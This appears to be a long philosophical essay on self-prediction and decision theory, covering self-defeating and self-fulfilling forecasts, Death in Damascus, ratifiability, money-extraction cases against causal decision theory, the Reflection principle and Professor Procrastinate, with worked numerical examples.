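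Ismael argues that determinism does not guarantee an all-knowing predictor, because only the *total* state of the world fixes the future and nothing inside the world can have information about all of it. What happens in a room tomorrow, for example, can depend on anything now within a light-day of it, and the signals now leaving those places have not yet reached the room. This is a good reason to doubt that there could be an all-knowing predictor, but the predictor of the box fails for a different reason, which Ismael also explains. The forecast is one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor has to predict its own forecast first. Even someone who has read the box's program, and so knows everything relevant, cannot announce a correct forecast.

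The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* compares the paradox with the halting problem, the result that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In the post's example, a machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its forecasts. If Bob hears that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he refuses to do it, and if he hears that he is less likely to do it, he does it. Three assumptions cannot all be true: that some process predicts every process correctly, that another process always does the opposite of what it hears, and that someone could connect the two. For the halting problem, people usually give up the first assumption, because if a perfect halting tester existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the tester on itself and then did the opposite of the result.

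Ismael rejects a related argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why people cannot in general know their decisions in advance. She thinks limits on computation are irrelevant, because someone who could quickly simulate their own decision could still use the result to decide differently. The light box example supports her view, because it has the same self-defeating structure as the halting problem but computes a very simple function.

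### Forecasts that stay accurate once the agent knows them

A predictor has more room if it can announce a probability. Let *p* be the announced probability that the agent will do something, and let f(p) be the probability that it will do it once it knows *p*. The forecast is accurate only if

p = f(p)

A value of *p* that meets this condition is a *fixed point* of f. Reaber, in *Rational Feedback*, applies the condition to an agent's own credences. Suppose an agent is certain that if its credence in some proposition is *c*, the chance that the proposition will be true is f(c). If it knows that its credence is *c*, it also knows that the chance is f(c). A principle due to David Lewis requires credences to match known chances, so the agent is rational only if c = f(c). This assumes that the agent knows its own credences exactly.

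For Bob, f(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is 0.5 or more. Only 0 and 1 could be fixed points, since f takes no other values, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so no forecast that Bob hears can be accurate. If he instead tosses a fair coin whenever he hears exactly 0.5, then f(0.5) = 0.5 and that forecast is accurate. (Reflective oracles, a device for modelling agents that predict one another, depend on similar randomising.) A forecast of 50% is also accurate for an agent that does something (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%, since its rule is f(p) = 1 − p. This contradicts Scriven's view that a contrapredictive agent could use that rule to defeat statistical forecasts just as easily.

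Most people are less contrary than Bob. Suppose that the student is more likely to study if she hears that she will probably skip, so that her probability of skipping is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If she hears that she is certain to study (p = 0), she relaxes and skips with probability 0.9. If she hears that she is certain to skip (p = 1), she skips with probability 0.3. A forecast of 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.36, and announcing 0.36 raises it to 0.684. The accurate forecast lies between these values:

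p = 0.9 − 0.6p
1.6p = 0.9
p = 0.5625

An accurate forecast exists whenever f is *continuous*, meaning it has no jumps. To prove this, let g(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(p) always lies between 0 and 1, g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. Because g is also continuous, it cannot change sign without passing through 0, so g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1, and for that p, f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon used the theorem to argue that pollsters can normally publish an accurate election forecast even if the forecast changes how people vote.

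Scriven replied that the vote in an election can jump when the published forecast crosses 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but 4% of voters desert her if the forecast gives her more than half. Any forecast above 50% then leaves her with 48%, and any other forecast leaves her with 52%, so no published forecast is correct.

Sharp jumps are less plausible in one person's response to her own credences. Reaber argues that cases without a fixed point arise only for agents far more idealised than human beings. A real Bob would sometimes mistake a forecast of 0.499 for one of 0.501. If the chance of such errors varied smoothly with the forecast, his response would change steeply instead of jumping, and it would have a fixed point.

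Even when f is continuous, a problem can arise if the chance of the event depends on the agent's credences at more than one time. Reaber imagines a mind reader who checks an agent's credence twice and sets the chance of the event to the difference between the two values. If the agent holds the same credence both times, the chance is 0, so only a credence of 0 is accurate. But if the agent's credence is 0 at the first check, any credence *y* at the second is accurate, because the difference between 0 and *y* is *y*. An agent that expects to move to a nonzero *y* therefore cannot rationally start at 0.

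### Predictions that make themselves true

Some functions have several fixed points. In one of Reaber's examples, you plan to ask out a classmate, Laila, who can read your mind and will say yes if and only if you expect her to. Whichever answer you are certain she will give, you will be right. Evidence about Laila does not tell you which to believe. A rule such as "choose the fixed point closest to 0.5" would not help either, since the fixed points here, 0 and 1, are equally close.

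According to Holton's *Free Will XV*, the philosopher David Velleman thinks an intention is a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. If the diner forms such a belief about ordering red, she orders red, and the same goes for white. She can correctly affirm either belief, although they cannot both be true. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. Her evidence cannot settle what to believe about her order, because some of that evidence will not exist until she has formed the belief. This freedom concerns what she is entitled to believe, so she could have it even if the laws of physics already fixed what she will order.

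One objection is that the diner's belief that she will order red becomes good evidence for itself only once she holds it, so she formed it without that evidence. A defender can answer that she knew in advance that whichever belief she formed would be true, so it is hard to see what error she would avoid by requiring evidence first.

Hieronymi's account of decision suggests a deeper objection. Because she separates evidence from reasons for acting, she holds that no one can believe something at will. The diner's liking for red is a good reason to order it but no evidence that she will. On Hieronymi's account, the diner can move directly from her reasons for ordering red to the view that she will order it, without first gathering evidence that she usually does what she decides. This gives her what Velleman wants, a view of her future that evidence does not settle, without treating her intention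 as an ordinary belief that she picked because she liked it.

The view also requires a close connection between the belief and the act. Suppose the chance that Vavova's runner keeps up her training rises with her confidence p, from 0.3 if she has none to 0.7 if she is certain of success, according to f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. If she is 90% confident, her chance is only 0.66, so she is overconfident. The only accurate credence is 0.5, so she has no epistemic freedom about whether she will succeed. Ismael avoids this difficulty by applying the idea to the decision. People do not always do what they decide to do, but they cannot be wrong about what they are deciding to do. An agent can therefore choose freely and then estimate how likely it is to carry out the decision.

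A belief's truth also doesn't show that the agent had good grounds for it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, discuss an experiment from the 1960s in which researchers chose about 20% of a school's pupils at random and told their teachers to expect striking intellectual gains. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than the others, even though the prediction had no basis. Later reviewers caution against exaggerating such effects. King and Mertens point out that self-fulfilling predictions produce no error signal. Similarly, if the student gives up on studying because she expects to skip, her forecast is correct and no error prompts her to reconsider.

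### What gives way when the forecast is the agent's own

An agent cannot have an accurate forecast of its own action, know what the forecast is, and be certain to do the opposite. Of these three conditions, accuracy is usually the one that fails. For example, a student writes in her diary on Monday that she will skip studying on Thursday, and on Thursday she reads the entry and studies to prove it wrong. Her forecast was false, but she is not incoherent, because by the time she opens her books she expects to study.

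A strict contrarian, who does the opposite of whatever she predicts she will do, cannot know an accurate forecast of her act unless the act is random. A friend could write down a correct forecast and keep it in a sealed envelope, so that she cannot use it in deciding. If she insists on knowing an accurate forecast, its probability must be a fixed point of her response, meaning that it must equal the probability that she performs the act once she knows the forecast. She must then act randomly, for example by tossing a coin and assigning each option a probability of 0.5.

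The student might try to defy every forecast, including the one she makes after deciding to rebel. If she decides to study, she predicts that she will study, so she decides to skip, and so on. Lewis and Richardson note that a predictor cannot escape Scriven's argument by reversing its prediction, because the agent will violate whichever prediction is *final*. But when the student is both predictor and agent, the reversals have to stop when she acts. If she studies on purpose and knows it, her last forecast was that she would study, and she defied only the earlier ones. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* makes a similar point about Bob. If he cannot help forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, he can never rebel against his own predictions, though he can still rebel against other people's.

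Acting against one's own forecast is incoherent only if the agent keeps the forecast while knowing that holding it will make it false. A student who is certain that she won't study, and that this belief will make her study, has beliefs that cannot all be true. She can give up the forecast, stop being contrary or leave the choice to chance. If she gives up the forecast before she acts, the forecast she defied was not her final one.

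## Choices that look wrong once they are expected

The student who studied to disprove her diary wanted to be contrary, but an agent without that wish can also turn away from an option because it expects to take it. This happens when leaning towards the option is evidence that it will turn out badly. The usual example is a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there, because Death's appointment book, written weeks earlier from very reliable predictions, listed Aleppo for that day.

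### Death in Damascus

Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, the man values survival at 100 and death at 0, and the trip to Aleppo costs him 8. Let *p* be his credence that he will stay in Damascus. His credence that Death will be in Damascus is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. He can no longer influence the book, so causal decision theory uses this same credence to value both options:

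- Damascus: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 90 − 80p
- Aleppo: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8p) − 8 = 2 + 80p

If he is certain that he will stay, Damascus is worth 10 and Aleppo 82, so he should leave. If he is certain that he will leave, Damascus is worth 90 and Aleppo 2, so he should stay. The values are equal only at p = 0.55, where both are 46. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, his prediction of his own choice changes which option is better, because it moves the two values in opposite directions.

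An evidential agent does not have this problem. It values Damascus at 0.1 × 100 = 10 and Aleppo at 10 − 8 = 2, and these values do not depend on *p* as long as it has not ruled out either city. The Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus* explains that such an agent expects to die in either city, so it chooses the one where its last days will be more comfortable.

### Ratifiability and its difficulties

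Jeffrey's test of ratifiability identifies what is wrong with both cities from the causal point of view. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, states the causal version formally. Write δA for the decision to do A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

U(A | δA) ≥ U(B | δA)

where U(B | δA) = Σ P(K | δA) × U(K & B), and each K is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on what the agent does. The test works only if deciding is separate from acting. Otherwise the man could not consider leaving for Aleppo on the supposition that he has decided to stay.

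If he supposes he has decided to stay, leaving is worth 72 more than staying, but if he supposes he has decided to leave, staying is worth 88 more. So neither option is ratifiable, and a rule that permits only ratifiable choices forbids both.

Defenders of the rule can let him randomise. Suppose he decides to use a device that has a 55% chance of sending him to Damascus, and this decision leaves him 54% confident that Death will be there. Both cities are then worth 46, so he has no reason to change his mind, and using the device is ratifiable. But Gibbard noticed a weakness in this solution, which *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (Harper, 2022) discusses at length. Once the man supposes he has decided on the device, staying for certain looks exactly as good to him, and so does any other mixture, so he has no reason to prefer the device.

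A ratifiable option can also be bad. The philosopher Andy Egan had tentatively accepted ratifiability as a requirement until Anil Gupta gave him this example. A woman can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of the way certain lesions are distributed, people who choose cigars would do a little better with cigarettes, people who choose cigarettes would do a little better with cigars, and both groups would do much worse if they didn't smoke. Only the people who don't smoke have chosen what is best for them. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable choice, but if she is wavering between cigars and cigarettes, she has excellent evidence that it would be the worst choice for her.

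### Deliberating until the inclination settles

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a model in which the agent learns from its own leanings before it chooses. As Joyce describes it, the agent first calculates the causal value of each option from its current credences. It then becomes more confident that it will take the options worth more than its average prospects, and less confident that it will take those worth less. This makes sense because the agent expects to do what it judges best, so its latest calculation is evidence about what it will do. The new credences change the values, so the agent repeats the process.

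One rule for the second step multiplies the credence in each option by that option's value divided by the average value:

new p = p × U(Damascus) / [p × U(Damascus) + (1 − p) × U(Aleppo)]

The rule requires a scale on which the worst outcome is worth 0. The worst outcome here is dying in Aleppo, at −8, so we add 8 to every value before applying the rule. If the man is 90% sure at first that he will stay, Damascus is worth 18 + 8 = 26 and Aleppo 74 + 8 = 82, and

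new p = (0.9 × 26) / (0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 82) = 23.4 / 31.6 ≈ 0.741

Repeating the calculation gives these results, with the values on the original scale:

| Step | p | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 18.0 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 0.741 | 30.8 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 40.8 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

The man's credence approaches 0.55, where neither city looks better and he has no reason to revise it further.

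He gets there only because he adjusts gradually. If at every step he became certain that he would choose whichever city looked better, *p* would jump from 0.9 to 0 and then alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Skyrms proves that smooth, continuous adjustment towards the better option always leads to the resting point. Let *y* = *p* − 0.55. When *y* is positive, Aleppo is better, so *p* falls, and when *y* is negative, Damascus is better, so *p* rises. In both cases *y*² keeps shrinking towards 0. Skyrms also proves that an agent that adjusts in jumps will settle if it shortens its jumps each time it notices it has gone in a circle.

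### What to do at the resting point

At p = 0.55 the man has used all the evidence his inclinations provide, but he still has to choose a city. Joyce thinks he may stay, leave, or toss a coin with any bias, since all of these are worth 46. He can *pick*, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, also requires that a rational person be unable to foresee regretting her decision, and the man can foresee regretting either city. Arntzenius's tentative solution, which Harper quotes, is that a "mixed decision" is just having certain credences about one's acts when deliberation ends. Decision theory would then assess the man's credence of 0.55 but not where he goes. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

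Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a reason for the man to stay as often as he expects to. If he often ends deliberations of this kind 55% confident that he will stay, but stays 90% of the time, he has overlooked evidence about himself. They therefore assume that a causal agent will toss a mental coin whose bias matches its credences. This doesn't save the agent in their version of the story, because Death can predict the coin toss too.

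Joyce rejects the ban on foreseeable regret. He argues that the value of 46 for Damascus already takes the man's regrets into account, so penalising an option for being unratifiable would count the same fact twice. Damascus is worth 10 if the man decides on it and 90 if he decides on Aleppo, and 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 90 = 46. The sum is correct, but 40.5 of the 46 comes from the case in which the man goes to Aleppo and so will not be in Damascus to benefit.

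Harper long defended ratifiability as a requirement, but he says Joyce's arguments have nearly persuaded him to give it up. One of his remaining doubts rests on a computation by Sona Ghosh, in which Joyce's equations seemed to imply that the agent must pick the ratifiable mixture. This doubt is weak because one of the three equations is a weighted average of the other two, so they allow the mixture any probability from 0 to 1. Changing a thirteenth decimal place also changed the answer, according to a footnote.

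The philosopher Arif Ahmed raises a challenge that is harder to answer. At the resting point, the man values each city at 46, but he believes he has only a 10% chance of surviving, because Death is right 90% of the time, so his expected value is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 6.4. Suppose someone offers him a fair coin for a price of 1, and Death cannot predict how it will land. With the coin he would survive half the time and make the trip half the time, which is worth 50 − 4 = 46 before the price. An evidential agent would pay up to 36 for the coin. A causal agent would pay nothing, since it already values each city at 46. Ahmed calls this "absurd advice".

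Harper quotes Joyce's answer. The man will probably die in the city he chooses and would probably survive in the other, but he cannot know which is which until he has chosen. On the evidence he has when he chooses, each city is worth as much as the coin. Joyce agrees that the man should pay if the offer comes earlier, to avoid having to choose between the cities. At that point he is still predicting his later choice, and he can predict that it will probably kill him. A causal agent would therefore pay for the coin in advance but refuse to pay for it when the time comes to choose.

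### Egan's cases

Unlike Death in Damascus, the cases Egan published in 2007 have a safe option, and he argued that causal decision theory wrongly tells the agent to reject it. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If he starts out thinking he is probably not a psychopath, pressing has the higher causal value. Egan reports that nearly everyone finds pressing irrational.

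Joyce gives a companion case in which a citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion. Of those people, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, but they always miss. Of the others, 10% can, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and holding fire 0. The citizen's initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so shooting has a causal value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the evidential value of shooting is about −17.

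Joyce thinks Egan has misapplied the theory, because an agent should act on its expected utilities only when they reflect all the free evidence about what its acts would cause. A blackjack player would be foolish to ask for another card without first looking at her face-down card. Similarly, when the citizen finds that shooting looks best, she becomes more confident that she will shoot, and so more confident that she has the lesion. Her deliberation settles when her credence that she has the lesion reaches 0.25. The expected utility of shooting is then 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, which is no better than holding fire. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise thinks that causal decision theory tells Paul to become undecided about the button and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

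Joyce's solution still permits the citizen to shoot, which many people will not accept. He answers that people tend to favour the status quo and to avoid risks when they could gain something. If the despot is instead on his way to murder ten innocent people, every outcome is worth 10 less and the decision is formally the same, but some people no longer feel comfortable not shooting. Harper suspects that a moral objection to killing also influences readers, even though Joyce tells them to set it aside.

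These are good reasons to distrust quick intuitions about the case, but they do not help much when the evidence becomes extreme. Suppose 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and 0.1% of the others do. If the citizen shoots, she will then be more than 99% sure that she has missed. Joyce accepts that she should still be indifferent at the resting point, because nearly everyone who holds fire passes up an excellent chance to kill the despot. This is true, but everyone who holds fire ends up with 0, while nearly everyone who shoots ends up with −30.

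*Smokers and psychos* argues instead that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. A convinced two-boxer can accept this defence, but it gives anyone who doubts two-boxing no new reason to trust the theory.

### Extracting money from a causal agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a case in which a causal agent willingly hands money to a seller. She offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he knows all of this.

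Whichever box he buys, it has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. It is therefore worth 75 cents on average, and he loses 25 cents. An evidential agent keeps its dollar. A causal agent reasons from its present credences about what the seller predicted. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy the first box and the second box, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

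- credence that the first box is full = p₀ + p₂
- credence that the second box is full = p₀ + p₁
- sum of the two = 1 + p₀

Since the sum is at least 1, he must give at least one box a credence of 0.5 or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so buying it seems to gain him at least 50 cents, and he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Further deliberation would not stop him from buying a box. Suppose that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. The buyer's deliberation then settles on a credence of 0.5 that he will buy each box and 0 that he will buy neither. With those credences, each box is about 56% likely to be full, so he expects to gain about 69 cents by buying either one.

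The buyer can consistently believe that each box, considered separately, is more likely full than empty, and that the box he buys is probably empty, because the seller probably foresaw that he would buy it. He acts on his predictions of consequences, as causal decision theory understands them, but against his forecast of his own profit, which is just as much a part of his world model. Saying that he acts against his own model therefore assumes that this forecast should have guided him, which a causal theorist denies. That denial is harder to defend here than in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could have walked away without losing anything, whereas the two-boxer can complain that the predictor left her no million to take.

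In a second, sharper version of the conflict, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he predicts that he will buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He has now lost money for certain, although he could have kept all of it by refusing both offers.

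If he had not paid, he would have valued a purchase at −25 cents on Monday and at +50 cents or more on Tuesday. Between the two days he learns nothing about the boxes, and the seller does not touch them. His valuation changes only because he treats the purchase as an event to predict on Monday and as an option on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent that wanted to be a one-boxer before the prediction can explain why it later takes both boxes. It can no longer influence what is in the opaque box. The buyer cannot give that explanation, because he had no influence over the boxes on either day.

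### How a causal theorist can answer

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He will value at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys will contain only about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

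The buyer would profit by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller cannot predict, since he would then find the $3 half the time. But causal decision theory gives him no reason to toss a coin, because tossing between two boxes is never worth more than taking the better one. The seller can also discourage coin tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss. Ratifiability doesn't help either, because if he decides on one box, the other looks better, and if he decides to buy neither, both look worth buying.

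In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that buying was never the right choice. On his version of the theory, an option must maximise expected utility at the moment the agent chooses it, when the agent's credences already reflect the choice. No option meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average, does better than evidential agents, and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, Schwarz thinks that either buying neither box is still intuitively better than buying one, or the norms of rationality do not apply. Paying 20 cents on Monday is then a sensible precaution for someone who expects to do something stupid on Tuesday. This defence keeps the theory from recommending a loss, but it gives a predictable buyer no clear guidance about what to do on Tuesday.

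Other replies change the theory to give that guidance. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who call their first case "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, suggest letting the buyer hold a set of credences instead of a single one and judge each option by the least favourable credence in the set. One credence in the set makes the first box probably empty and another makes the second probably empty, so he buys neither, yet he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion in a closely related case that also has a safe third option. Under another proposal, the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday. That would avoid the certain loss, but not the average loss when the seller makes only one offer.

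Schwarz finds a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle A, B, C, A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box in the cycle, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it decides to keep A, the predictor has probably put $100 in B, so swapping looks $40 better. If it decides to swap, A probably holds the debt and B nothing, so swapping still looks $40 better. Swapping is therefore ratifiable, but agents who swap typically end up $60 poorer, while those who keep their box typically break even.

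Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem. The agent that swaps was probably holding a debt of $100, and paying $60 to get rid of it was a good deal. The agent that keeps its box was probably holding an empty one and turned down the chance to get $100 for $60. By causal standards the second agent chose badly, and it does better only because the predictor filled the boxes more favourably for agents who don't swap.

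## Agreement with one's later beliefs and later choices

The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale disagrees with his later self about whether to buy a box. People also guard against their own later judgement when they put the alarm clock across the room or leave their credit cards at home. Doing so may be wise, or it may show that something is wrong with their present judgement. The argument that something must be wrong is clearest for beliefs.

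### Losing money to one's own future beliefs

With P₀ for an agent's present credence and Pₜ for her credence at a later time, van Fraassen's Reflection principle is

P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that it will snow on Friday and is certain that tomorrow her credence will be 0.8. Today she thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it snows, so she will sell one to a bookmaker for 50 cents. Tomorrow she will think 80 cents is fair, so she will buy the bet back for 80 cents.

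| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the bet today for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Buy it back tomorrow for $0.80 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |

She loses 30 cents whatever the weather, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about snow that she doesn't. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

Briggs sets out the general version, which also works against an agent who is unsure what she will believe. Suppose the woman thinks there is only a 40% chance that her credence in snow will be 0.8 tomorrow, but her credence in snow is still 0.5 when she supposes that it will be. The bookmaker now buys the first bet on the condition that her credence rises to 0.8, and calls it off otherwise. He adds a side bet that pays her 18 cents if her credence rises to 0.8 and costs her 12 cents if it doesn't. She thinks the side bet is fair, because 0.4 × 18 = 0.6 ×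 12. If her credence rises, she loses 30 cents on snow and wins 18 on the side bet, so she loses 12 cents overall. If it doesn't, she loses 12 cents on the side bet.

She could avoid the loss by foreseeing the whole series and refusing the first bet. Levi and Patrick Maher have made this objection, though Briggs thinks Skyrms has answered it. Even if she refuses, she can foresee that her present and future prices for the same bet will differ, and the question is whether that is a defect.

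### Expecting to believe something false

It is often unreasonable to adopt now the beliefs you expect to hold later. David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the Reflection principle, if you are certain that you will have taken LSQ by tomorrow, you should be 99% confident today that you can fly. William Talbott gives an example that involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you eat spaghetti about 10% of the time. Under Reflection, you should be 10% confident now that you are eating spaghetti, even though you can see it in front of you.

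Van Fraassen has defended the principle against such cases. Among other things, he suggests, as Spohn reports in *Strategic Rationality*, that the opinions a person has after such a change may not really be *her* future opinions, because her mental life has in a sense stopped or paused. Spohn replies that this takes too narrow a view of what it is to remain the same person. It is hard to believe, for example, that someone stops being herself when she forgets a dinner.

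Christensen himself responds that a person's beliefs at different times need not fit together, any more than two people's beliefs must. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could reason or plan without relying on conclusions she reached earlier. Christensen's response would also undermine a similar betting argument for *conditionalisation*, the standard rule that when an agent learns E, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E.

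Briggs instead argues that a sure loss can reveal either incoherence or mere self-doubt. A set of bets reveals *incoherence* if it loses money in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs. It reveals *self-doubt* if it loses only in worlds where the agent has the beliefs that lead her to accept the bets. Suppose that today you sell a bet that you can fly, expecting to buy it back tomorrow at 99 cents. You lose only if the drug convinces you that you can fly. If it fails, you never buy the bet back, and you keep what the bookmaker paid you. Your present beliefs, that you can't fly and that you will soon think you can, may both be true.

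Someone who suspects that two of her beliefs contradict each other is similarly bound to be wrong somewhere, because either she is wrong about what she believes or one of the two beliefs is false. But her suspicion is coherent, since people do hold contradictory beliefs. The betting argument for conditionalisation involves no beliefs about one's own beliefs, so Briggs can accept it while rejecting the argument for Reflection.

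Briggs still holds that an agent should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will learn only truths and will conditionalise on them. The proof assumes that she knows her own credences, that she will learn exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence, and that she is sure conditionalisation is the right rule. Such an agent can reach a credence of 0.8 in snow only by learning something that makes snow 80% likely given her current credences. So if she supposes that she will reach 0.8, she is supposing that she will learn one of those things, and on that supposition her current credence in snow is already 0.8.

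Hardly anyone is certain of learning perfectly, so Briggs adds a correction, D, for the amount by which the agent expects her later credence to exceed what her evidence will support:

P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x − D

In Maher's example, Persi the magician is 90% likely to know how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. Your evidence will then support a credence of 0.95, but you will have a credence of 1, so D is 0.05. Your present confidence in heads, given that you will be certain of it, should therefore be 95%. In the drug example, D is nearly 0.99, so learning that you will believe you can fly should not change your present opinion.

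The correction can also be zero in cases where deferring to one's later beliefs seems intuitively wrong. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for an important discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens thinks she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks she should doubt it now, provided that she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. Briggs seems right, because the scientist already has evidence against her hypothesis in the record of other small-town discoveries.

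### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to act on the opinions the sirens would give him. An agent who trusts her present judgement over her later judgement still has to plan for the choices she will make later.

Spohn gives a numerical example in which a man is going to a dinner party in the country, where he will enjoy the wine. He can drive there or take a cab. If he takes a cab, he must also return by cab, but if he drives, he can choose after dinner whether to drive home or take a cab. While sober, he thinks that driving home drunk would be dangerous, but he knows that after dinner he will think the risk negligible and the cab a waste of money.

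| Plan | Value when sober | Value after dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Cab both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, cab home | −30 | −30 |
| Drive both ways | −50 | −5 |

The economists Robert Strotz and Peter Hammond distinguished naive from sophisticated choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen added resolute choice.

- A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and ignores whether he will carry it out. The man drives to the party, meaning to take a cab home. After dinner he compares −30 with −5 and drives, which by his sober judgement is the worst result.
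- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will do later and picks the best plan that he will in fact carry out. The man foresees that if he takes the car he will drive home, so he compares −40 with −50 and orders a cab.
- A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and then carries it out because he has adopted it. The man drives to the party and takes a cab home, for −30.

The resolute man does best by sober standards. He saves 10 compared with the sophisticated man, who pays for an extra cab because he can't trust himself. Resolution would also save the passenger in Parfit's desert, who could honestly promise to pay the driver. But the resolute man has to take the cab home even though, at that point, he thinks it is 25 worse than driving. Spohn calls it "beyond dispute" that a plan may include only steps the agent will judge best when the time comes. McClennen rejected this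 constraint, and people sometimes keep resolutions they no longer feel like keeping.

Resolute choice is available only to someone who can rely on his resolve, however. The naive man and the resolute man both drive to the party with the same plan, and they differ only in whether they keep to it. Someone who has driven home drunk after the last five parties has good evidence about which of them he is. (An agent that could rewrite its own decision rule might make itself resolute in advance.)

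### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known case of this kind in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepts, he will probably keep putting the review off and never write it. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 100, declining is worth 50, because the editor will find someone else, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If the chance that he would write it is 10%, then

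- accepting: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
- declining: 50

*Actualists* hold that what he ought to do now depends on what he would in fact do later, so he should decline. In the original debate, they assume that what he would do is a settled fact. The calculation above adapts their view to someone who has only a probability, so he should accept only if the chance that he would write the review is at least 50%. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to do his part in the best course of action open to him. Nothing prevents him from writing the review, so he should accept and then write it.

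Both views have uncomfortable consequences. Actualists have to say that the professor ought to accept and write the review, but that he ought not to accept. They also seem to let him escape a duty by being lazy. Possibilists advise him to accept, which will probably lead to the worst result, where the editor gets no review at all. The choice between the views is hard enough that the philosopher Holly Goldman defended actualism in 1976 and possibilism in 1978.

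White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, asks what someone in this position should do, given his evidence about himself. White points out that Levi's ban on predicting one's present options does not answer this question, because the professor is deciding what to do today but predicting what he will do next month. Marušić objects more broadly that anyone who consults evidence about whether he will do something that is up to him is treating it as if it were not up to him. White answers that the professor can admit that he will be fully responsible for not writing the review. The professor denies only that a decision today would settle whether he writes it, because he suspects that he would abandon the decision.

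This does not allow him to cite his *present* unwillingness. If he declines because he has already decided never to write the review, he can change that decision. A person who refuses to save a drowning child cannot defend himself by predicting that he won't save the child.

### Managing a weakness and exploiting it

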